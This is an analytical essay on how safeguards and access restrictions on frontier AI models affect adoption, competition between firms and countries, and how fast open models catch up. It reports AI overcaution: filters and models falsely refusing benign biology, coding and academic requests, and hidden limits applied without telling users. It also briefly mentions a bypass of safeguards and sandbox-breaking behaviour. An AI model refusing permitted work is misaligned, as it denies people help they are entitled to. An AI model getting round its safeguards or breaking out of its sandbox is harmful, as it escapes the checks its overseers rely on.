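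A block doesn't always end the task, because Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, which reduced its successes by about one in 12. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, any task that triggered the safeguards counted as a failure for the older Fable 5. It scored 17.1% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%, though Opus 5 is newer and might have scored higher anyway.

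Measured rates of false refusal vary widely depending on which harmless requests the testers choose. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models on public sets of prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a harder set. FalseReject doesn't resemble ordinary work, so the higher rates show where models fail but not how often a typical customer would encounter a false refusal.

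The same paper separates refusals by the model from blocks by the filters around it. On another difficult set of prompts, filters blocked 17.4% of those sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Filters accounted for almost three quarters of the combined total. That is fairly good news for customers, because a developer can retrain a filter without training a new model.

Biology had some of the highest rates of refusal for benign requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though there were only 12 such prompts, each run five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, benign or otherwise, in the standard version of the test. A biologist might prefer those two models, but they also gave very little protection against the riskier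 requests.

A tester who goes by seconds0 found a similar pattern when Fable 5 came out. Its filters blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's filters blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, a higher rate than for virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small, but the filters clearly block far more than weapons research.

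### Complaints from customers

Some customers responded by looking for other suppliers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. Luta Security, a cybersecurity firm, complained that safeguards added in July slowed defenders down by sending coding and debugging work to Opus 4.8. Both accounts are plausible and come from people who deal with affected users, but neither includes a count of lost hours or customers.

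Hidden safeguards can do more damage than visible ones, because a firm that unknowingly gets a worse answer may build on it instead of trying another model, as it could after a visible refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on requests about developing advanced language models and didn't tell users when those limits applied. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism it apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

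Rules about data can also keep customers away, even when the model never refuses their requests. Anthropic at first required that all traffic on Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Businesses objected that this made the models hard to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A hospital that can't let a supplier store patient records could not use the model at all, even for work unrelated to security or biology.

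### How Anthropic eased Fable's safeguards

The false alarms were partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the filters block anyway. A wide margin catches more disguised attacks, and someone who barely evades the filters still gets only something harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's, then loosened most of it over five months.

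| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches and sends most biology questions to Opus | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns from its suspension with a stricter cybersecurity filter | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | A retrained biology filter | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
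| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology questions the filter should allow, consulted experts and retrained the filter. People could then ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early tests of Fable 5.2. If the successive cuts compound, Fable now blocks about 84% less in cybersecurity than it did in July, and about 91% less in biology than at launch. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Blocks could also have fallen partly because frustrated users stopped asking. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust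 as the previous ones.

Commercial pressure probably helped. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* links the September changes to customers' complaints about refusals, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. A company that loses sales by refusing harmless work has a strong reason to make its filters more precise, and some temptation to loosen them too far.

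The remaining blocks mostly affect specialists. Fable still blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and most biological research. Pogorelec notes that companies on Claude's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity.

### When safeguards speed up diffusion

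A safeguard that slows some uses of a model may also make its release possible. Anthropic had made better safeguards a condition of selling Mythos-class models widely, and it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch. By June it judged the safeguards strong enough for general release, though they were still too broad. Most customers could then use nearly everything the model could do, while biologists mostly had to make do with Opus.

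Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Holding Fable 5 until the improved biology filter was ready on 7 August would have made everyone wait another 59 days, which fits that estimate. Because it launched in June, customers outside the blocked fields had about 40 days of use in that period, despite the suspension.

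Fable 5's return on 1 July from that suspension is further evidence. The US government had imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the technique had exposed little danger, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers got the model back with more false alarms and, if those tests were right, very little extra safety.

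Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic is comparing its choice only with a longer wait. It could also have launched in June with narrower safeguards, which would have spared biologists and programmers months of blocked requests. Whether that would have been reckless depends on how much the model would have helped an attacker. Anthropic's capability tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Given that result, I expect most developers, and certainly most governments, would prefer to start with broad safeguards.

 

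The evidence that safeguards reassure cautious buyers is weaker. Anthropic developed its replacement for the 30-day storage rule with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking, healthcare and law. The new system keeps the data on the customer's own cloud servers, and by default the customer does any human review. The number of companies that took part suggests that they care how a supplier monitors misuse. But the system mainly removes a worry that Anthropic's earlier rule had created. Anthropic's account doesn't include a group of firms that refused to buy a model until it had safeguards, which would be better evidence.

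### Uses that people find only by trying

Restriction also reduces the number of people who experiment with a model. Neither developers nor customers know in advance everything it is good for. Leicht argues that people work out how to use AI by using it widely, and that cutting off start-ups and ambitious firms therefore harms innovation and growth. Leicht calls the argument Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances.

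In a test at the investment firm Millennium, for example, Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash in the firm's internal systems that its engineers had failed to explain for several years, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff could not have tried this on their own, because the crash occurred in systems that only Millennium had. Sellers publicise their successes, so the example doesn't show how often such experiments succeed.

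When fewer organisations can use a model, it is less likely that one of them will discover a valuable new use. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a particular use during the restriction. With 50 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing at its launch, the chance that at least one finds it is about 5%. With 200, roughly its size after the June expansion, the chance is 18%. With 10,000, discovery is almost certain. Once one firm finds a use, others can copy it, so the economy can lose far more from a missed discovery than the profit the finder would have made.

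The odds are invented, and real organisations differ. Glasswing's members had unusual skill and plenty of free credits, which might make each more likely to find a new use. But most of them were looking for security flaws, so they were unlikely to discover a better way to run a warehouse. People can also find some uses with older models. Criminals, too, are more likely to find a new method of attack when more of them can experiment.

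Selling finished products built on a restricted model solves only part of the problem. Leicht expected that many customers might get the strongest models only in forms that trusted vendors designed for them. Claude Security already works roughly this way for companies outside the verification programme. They can have Mythos scan their code, but they can't try it on unrelated problems.

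## Whether being a few months behind the frontier matters

A firm that gets a better model late loses only what it would have done with that model in the meantime. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that this loss is small for most organisations, because they rarely lack intelligence. More often they lack the skill to redesign their work, managers with the authority to change it, data of their own, or the political ability to overcome resistance. Replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one adds little compared with fixing any of these.

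Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this is wrong for uses where firms or countries compete directly. A six-month-old model may be good enough to file invoices, but not to trade shares against someone who has a new one.

### Work that a better model doesn't speed up

Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. A frontier model can review old files, cross-check declarations and pick out anomalies, but existing models already do much of this. A better model improves the search, but the authority still has to justify every decision against a taxpayer in law, and the taxpayer can still bring an appeal that takes just as long.

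Suppose a fraud case takes 100 hours of staff time, 20 for analysis and 80 for legal work. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the case takes 1 − s + s/k of its former time. An older model that makes the analysis 10 times as fast cuts the case to 82 hours, so the same staff can handle 22% more cases. A new model that makes the analysis 20 times as fast cuts the case to 81 hours, so the staff can handle only about 1% more cases than with the older model.

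But if the new model can also do half of the 80 hours of legal work, the case takes 41 hours, and the staff handle twice as many cases as they did with the older model. So the argument is strong when a new model does the same steps a bit better, but weak when it takes over a step that people used to do. Nobody knows in advance which the next model will do.

Their other example is hospital records. From 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitising them under the HITECH Act. More than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day completing those records and about a quarter with patients. Hospitals had the technology but didn't know how to use it well. This is good evidence that buying a technology doesn't guarantee a benefit, but weaker evidence about whether the quality of AI models matters, because a model good enough to write the records would remove much of the work the software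 created.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument from history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric power. If AI takes anything like as long, a nine-week wait for a Mythos-class model hardly matters. But AI could spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can rent a model in an afternoon and needs no new building.

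In poorer countries the limits are often more basic. In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argue that most customers need an affordable model that works in their language and runs on weak infrastructure, not the most advanced one, and that many can't raise the money to install it. But they also argue that restrictions can deter governments regardless of a model's quality, because governments plan digital infrastructure over several years and won't build important systems on a supplier whose access rules might suddenly change. That worry is easy to understand after Fable 5 went offline in June.

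### What the adoption surveys measure

If organisations are the bottleneck, many firms should be using AI a little and few should be using it heavily. The US Census Bureau has the best sample for checking this. It surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, and returns to each business every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

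Since November 2025, the Census Bureau has asked whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. The old question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, but the new wording probably accounts for much of that increase. The series broke again in October, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order.

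The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December to May, based on the survey question's November 2025 wording. The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data. A business would count as using AI if one employee had once asked a chatbot to draft an advert, as would a business with a fully automated claims department.

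Other sources give much higher rates, largely because they cover different firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on a McKinsey survey that asks people about their own organisations. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report the next round of that survey. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which is not typical of businesses in general.

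Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts the customers who paid for an AI product in a given month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that this measure leaves out free tools and can't show how heavily anyone uses a subscription.

Three more sources add detail and cover other countries. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used extra Census questions about where in a business people use AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives about AI's effects. The British government's figures come from telephone interviews, described in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports the main result in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

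| Source | Sample | Question or measure | Result | Any use or deep use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US businesses, nationally representative | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, September to October 2026 | Any use |
| Bonney and colleagues | Same survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Which functions and tasks use AI | 18% of firms use it, and 57% of those in three or fewer functions | Both |
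| McKinsey 2025, via Stanford HAI | Respondents worldwide | AI in at least one function, and stage of agent use | 88% use AI; under 10% have scaled up agents in nearly every function | Both |
| McKinsey 2026, via Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Whether the organisation is scaling up agents | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones | Deep use |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Use of AI, and its effects over three years | 69% of firms use it; nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs or productivity | Any use, and effects |
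| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's business customers, more than 85,000 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 | Any paid use |
| UK government, via Ingham | 3,503 businesses | Whether the business uses AI | 32%, up from 16% a year earlier | Any use |

Most of this fits the bottleneck argument. AI use is common but mostly shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, two thirds of firms that use AI do so only to help people with tasks, and only 2% report that it reduced employment.

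Garicano and Saa-Requejo overstate the evidence when they cite the AI Index as finding that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) account for a single-digit share of business activity. The figure is the share of respondents whose organisations had scaled up agents in a given function, so it doesn't show how much work the agents did. The figure is also getting old. Over the following year, the share of respondents at large organisations that were scaling up agents anywhere in the business rose from 27% to 40%, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

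Companies may also not know how much their staff use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares Census data with a survey of individuals. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Large firms employ more people, which explains part of the difference. Some of the rest probably comes from employees using a chatbot without telling anyone.

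These surveys don't show why firms use AI lightly, though. It may be because they haven't reorganised, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe, or because the models still make too many mistakes, in which case a better model would help a lot.

### Better models or better use of existing ones

The restrictions of 2026 provide a rough test. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' plans with what they later did. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it. The public couldn't use any Mythos-class model for most of that quarter, yet firms took up AI about as fast as they had planned. The match is not very surprising, because a firm doesn't need Mythos to start using a chatbot. Firms that had never heard of Mythos also couldn't have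 included it in their plans.

The growth in agents at large organisations is more informative, because agents depend more on a model's quality. McKinsey's survey ran from 4 May to 8 June, the day before Fable 5 went on sale. Apart from the few organisations in Glasswing, the large firms that scaled up agents over the previous year used weaker models. They might have done more with stronger ones, but they clearly hadn't run out of uses for the models they had.

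Anthropic's usage data comes closer to separating the effect of a better model from the effect of using an existing one better. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much users left Claude to decide in each session, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in the coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. Claude Code users also used better models more often, with 54% of their sessions running on Opus, compared with 10% in the other products. But among sessions on the less capable Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points.

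To produce a blog post, for example, the median user in chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median user in Claude Code wrote a single prompt. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That's plausible, but people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code in the first place. The ratings also measure delegation, not the value of the work, and all of this evidence concerns models that customers could already use. Anthropic also linked the usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, more than a third of whom expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so their answers are weak evidence about the average firm. An experiment that gave some firms a restricted model and similar firms the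 previous one would be much better evidence.

Access to AI is hardly a limit for Anthropic's own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts, but then ran short of attention. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many built tools to keep track of the agents instead.

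Garicano and Saa-Requejo could fairly cite this as support, because an organisational bottleneck appeared even at Anthropic, which had some of the best models in the world. But it appeared only after output had risen substantially, and most firms are far from that point. Anthropic also had both better models and unusually willing staff, so the study can't show which contributed more to the increase.

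Comparisons between countries also suggest that living near the frontier isn't enough to make AI use widespread. Stanford HAI reports that 28.3% of people in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025, which put the country 24th in the world, compared with 60.9% in Singapore, which has no frontier developer. Use generally rises with national income, but both countries are rich. The figures count any use of AI, and they come from a period when nearly anyone who could pay had access to the best public models. They therefore compare countries with roughly equal access and can't show how unequal access would affect use.

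### When a rival's model sets the standard

In some work, how well a model performs depends on the AI it competes against. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives cyber conflict, financial trading and the large-scale sale of services as examples. No fixed level of AI is good enough for these, because the level needed depends on how strong the opponent's AI is.

Suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million a year in profits from mispriced stocks, and they split the profits in proportion to the strength of their AI models. If the models are equally strong, each firm makes $5 million. If one firm gets a model twice as strong, it makes $6.7 million and the other makes $3.3 million, even though the other firm's model is no worse than before. Once the second firm catches up, each makes $5 million again.

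Late access reduces the second firm's profits by a third while it lasts. The economy loses almost nothing, because the firms divide the same $10 million throughout. Better models might make share prices a little more accurate, but most of one trader's gain is another's loss. Trading is therefore a much better example of restriction deciding who gets rich than of restriction slowing growth.

A company that loses to a cyber attacker may have to shut its factories or pay a ransom, and its loss is much larger than the attacker's gain. The gap between the two sides' AI capabilities is what matters. If a restriction keeps a new model from both attackers and a hospital, the hospital is no worse off than before. But if a hostile government or criminal gang has a model as strong as the new one, the hospital needs one of similar strength, rather than last year's model.

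Research races fall somewhere in between. When two companies are working on the same drug, the first to file a patent may get everything, so a two-month head start could decide the outcome. Who wins matters much less to patients, who would otherwise get the drug from the other company a little later. Much of the race is laboratory work and clinical trials that take years, during which a two-month difference in models might disappear.

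Few kinds of work are purely competitive or purely noncompetitive. Even a tax authority has opponents, because tax cheats can use AI to make false declarations look normal. If they get better at it, the authority will need a better model just to catch as many as it does now.

#### The head start for Glasswing's first partners

Leicht's main evidence of unequal access is that Glasswing's first partners, all American, had an eight-week head start over the next large group of members. According to Leicht, when Anthropic told the US government that it wanted to add more members, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

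As far as reports show, the partners used the time only to make their own systems safer. Leicht adds that early media reports suggested the National Security Agency might already have used Mythos for offensive operations. Later models could help with research, production and corporate espionage, and Leicht warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag in such uses "could quickly compound".

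A constant lag compounds only if the firms with early access use it to gain something that lasts, such as a patent, a long contract or profits that they reinvest. This could happen, but Leicht's essay contains no case of a Glasswing partner taking business from a competitor during those eight weeks, and fixing security flaws is an unlikely way to do so.

Access could also become unequal between firms in the same country. Leicht describes how rationing might favor companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists to get them onto an approved list over start-ups. Small firms already use AI less than large ones, even when anybody can buy it. In the Census survey, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. An approval process would give large firms another advantage, since a long application costs a small firm almost as much to fill in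 as it costs a large firm.

### The permanent periphery

Leicht extends the argument from firms to countries. People in San Francisco worry that AI will create a "permanent underclass" of workers, but Leicht thinks the 193 countries with no frontier developer have more reason to worry. The American economy gets much of the new wealth, and Americans, unlike voters in Portugal, can elect a government that taxes or regulates Anthropic and OpenAI.

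Those countries still face the harms of AI, because criminals abroad can use it against them and foreign competitors can use it to undercut their exporters. In Leicht's account, these countries would keep growing at about their usual pace rather than become poor, but the countries with frontier AI would grow much faster. Leicht calls this position the permanent periphery.

A country can therefore fall behind others without becoming worse off in absolute terms. Suppose two countries start with an average income of $50,000. One uses frontier AI and grows by 5% a year, a rate that Leicht says American industry insiders treat as a minimum. The other grows by 2%. After 20 years, average income is about $133,000 in the first country and $74,000 in the second. People in the second country are 49% richer than they were, and can probably buy better medicine and cheaper electronics. But their average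 income has fallen from 100% to 56% of the first country's.

People in the poorer country notice the difference when they compete with their neighbours for the same things. An engineer who could work in either country can earn $133,000 abroad, so a local employer has to offer about 1.8 times the local average to keep her. The same problem arises with imported machinery, military equipment and influence in negotiations.

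A short lag can't produce a gap like this. If the second country followed the first country's path three months behind, its average income after 20 years would be about $131,000, or 1.2% lower than the first country's. To end up on the periphery, it would also have to grow more slowly. That could happen if the lag kept lengthening, if the leaders turned each head start into a lasting advantage, or if the country used AI badly.

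Leicht mostly fears that countries will fall behind because of their own policies. A government worried about depending on American AI might tell public bodies to buy domestic models. If those models are worse, firms that rely on them will fall behind foreign competitors and ask for protection too, until barriers cover much of the economy. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Leicht doubts that Europe's ageing economies could do the same.

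Leicht agrees with Garicano and Saa-Requejo more than their conclusions suggest. Leicht also thinks that a country must use AI well, and recommends Danish-style labour rules that make it easy to dismiss workers but pay them generously while they retrain. They disagree about whether a country that reorganises well can prosper with a model that is a few months old. Leicht assumes that AI will keep advancing and that the best AI will dominate both the economy and power politics. If that's right, the work in which rivals set the standard could grow from a much smaller share of the economy in 2026 to most of it.

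### Which argument fits which sector

No survey measures how a few months' lag affects each sector, so the following table is a judgement based on how the work is done.

| Work | What matters most | Likely cost of being a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tax administration, hospital records | Law, approvals and old ways of working | Small |
| Restaurants, hotels, construction | Physical work; these sectors are among the lowest users of AI | Very small |
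| Software development | Quick testing and little preparation | Moderate, and larger if competitors have the new model |
| Share trading | Rivals' models | Large for the firm, small for the economy |
| Cyber defence | Attackers' models | Large if attackers have the new model |
| Drug research | The first patent, but also years of trials | Usually small, occasionally decisive |
| Outsourced services, export manufacturing | Price and quality compared with foreign producers | Small at first, larger if the lag lasts |

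The bottleneck argument fits better in the sectors where most people work, but Leicht's argument fits some of the sectors that use AI most. In Ramp's data, the information sector, which includes software, has had the highest rate of paid use since 2023, with finance and insurance close behind. Construction, accommodation and food services have the lowest rates. A restriction therefore tends to affect the firms that would have used the new model soonest, and an average across all firms hides much of this effect.

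### Guaranteed access or a shared open model

Leicht wants countries without a frontier developer to trade data centres for access to frontier models. American AI companies need more land, electricity and political support than they can easily find at home. An allied country could offer a site and cheap power in return for a contract that guarantees its firms access. If the company broke the contract, the country could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle data centre. If the US government tried to restrict access, the American companies that had paid for the data centre would lobby against it. A country with other leverage, such as a military base or an essential export, might get the same guarantee without hosting a data centre.

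The threat to cut the power is credible only against a long exclusion. Few governments would shut down a large data centre over a two-week delay, especially if their own hospitals and banks were using it. Lobbying might not help much either, since the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June despite the obvious harm to an American company. A company can reasonably promise to sell a foreign customer whatever it sells to Americans, but the promise would not cover a model that it sells to nobody.

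Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers, meaning rich or sizeable countries without a frontier developer, jointly pay for an open-weight model that stays one or two tiers behind the frontier. The model would give countries a fallback if the United States rations access or one company comes to control the market. They don't expect it to win customers from the best models. They would keep the weights open by default, whereas one detailed plan from others for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would close the model as it became more capable.

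They think the project is affordable because it doesn't aim for the frontier. Private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and only $12.4 billion in China, where developers have nevertheless built strong open models. But this comparison makes catching up look cheaper than it is, because, as Stanford HAI warns, the Chinese figure leaves out state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

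One reader, who had helped write a proposal for a CERN for AI, replied that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind. Another found the plan inconsistent, arguing that if competition between the labs already keeps models cheap, Europe should build businesses on top of them and save its money. The best answer is that the shared model is insurance. As an invented example, suppose a cut-off would cost the member countries $300 billion, has a 5% chance of happening each year, and would do half as much damage if they had their own model. The model would then be worth up to $7.5 billion a year, even if nobody needed it in a normal year. Its actual value depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much work an older model could do.

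An older model could do nearly all of the work the tax authority needs. It would be much less help to a trading firm, or to an agency defending a power grid against the newest attack tools, and only guaranteed access to frontier models would solve their problem. Such a guarantee also helps the tax authority, as long as whoever gave it honours it. Sharing an older model is safer in that respect, because nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded.

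Both plans need chips, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe chip production as the main short-run limit on AI. They cite a projection that AI processors will take 60% of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 lines in 2026 and 90% in 2027, much of it under long contracts with Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. A coalition would have to compete with those buyers, both to train its model and to run it for millions of users. Leicht's plan gets chips into the country sooner, but they belong to American companies. A country that owned some of the chips in its data centres could use them for frontier models in normal times and switch them to the open model if it lost access to the frontier ones.

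## How soon other developers match a restricted model

An open model is useful as insurance only if it stays reasonably close to the models it might have to replace. That depends on the catch-up lag, which is the time other developers need to match an earlier frontier model. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Withholding a model achieves very little once anyone can download an equally good one.

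### Cheaper training and the leader's advantage

Restrictions lose their effect over time partly because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues model how spending becomes performance in two steps, from dollars to computing operations and from operations to performance. They cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months.

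Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the growth in the number of developers who can afford a given level of performance, and "performance effect" for the increase in performance that a given budget buys.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on training a model with some new skill. At the rate above, a company with $10 million can match that model after about 22 months, and a university group with $1 million can match it after about 44. But by the time the company has the skill, the lab's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the lab still gets ten times as much for its budget as the company does.

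Real followers catch up much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used less than a tenth as many. It came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for GPT-5. If algorithms improved at the pace seen in image recognition, making up that difference in computation would have taken more than two and a half years. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and algorithms for language models may improve faster. Still, Moonshot probably had help that the simple model leaves out, such as knowing which methods had already worked for others.

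Leading developers can also stay ahead by spending more and publishing less. Spending rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Without such details, other developers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows them, or make the same discoveries themselves.

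Once other developers reach the best possible performance on a task, the leader has no advantage and restricting its model no longer matters for that task. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bank that wants to read cheques gains nothing from a frontier model.

### The cost of keeping a capability contained

A government that wants to contain a dangerous capability has to deal with everyone who can afford it, and falling costs keep adding to their number. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models this in five steps:

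1. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, and wants it if the value is higher.
2. After someone demonstrates the capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall.
3. More actors therefore want to acquire it, even if nobody's motives have changed.
4. The number who want it moves further above the number whom the government is willing to tolerate.
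5. The government has to stop the rest, and the burden may eventually exceed what it can sustain.

In this invented example, the cost of acquisition halves and the number of willing actors doubles every year. The government approves five actors, spends $1 million a year to stop each of the others, and has a budget of $30 million.

| Year | Cost of acquisition | Willing actors | Actors to stop | Enforcement cost |
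|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 million | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $32 million | 10 | 5 | $5 million |
| 2 | $16 million | 20 | 15 | $15 million |
| 3 | $8 million | 40 | 35 | $35 million |

The controls fail in year 3, even though the government has not relaxed them. An export control that doubled the cost of acquisition would delay the failure by a year, as would a method that halved the cost of stopping each actor. A rule that a few cloud companies applied to all their customers might last much longer, because its cost would hardly rise with the number of actors.

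In Sytsma's model, controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Judging by the five steps, governments have most influence over the cost of acquisition and the cost of enforcement, and very little over how fast chips and algorithms improve. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a capability but can't contain it permanently. Governments should use the delay to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

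The framework is too stylised for estimating how many years a government has. It concerns actors whom a government distrusts, but its early steps apply equally to an ordinary company that wants to sell a rival model, and a government usually has no reason to stop such a company.

### Measurements of the catch-up lag

Most researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model.

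Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from both a general index and a cyber index. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the cyber index combines about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can write code that exploits a security flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

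Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't look up.

| Source | Date | Tests | Method | Lag |
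|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI, general | 29 May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average for the best open models since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 16 October 2026 | About fifteen cyber tests | Time since closed models reached GLM-5.3's score | 6 to 7 months |
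| UK AISI | July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks, plus attacks on simulated networks | Release dates of closed models with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's task lengths | Trends fitted to open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, two of them non-public | One capability score per model, compared with the US trend | 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
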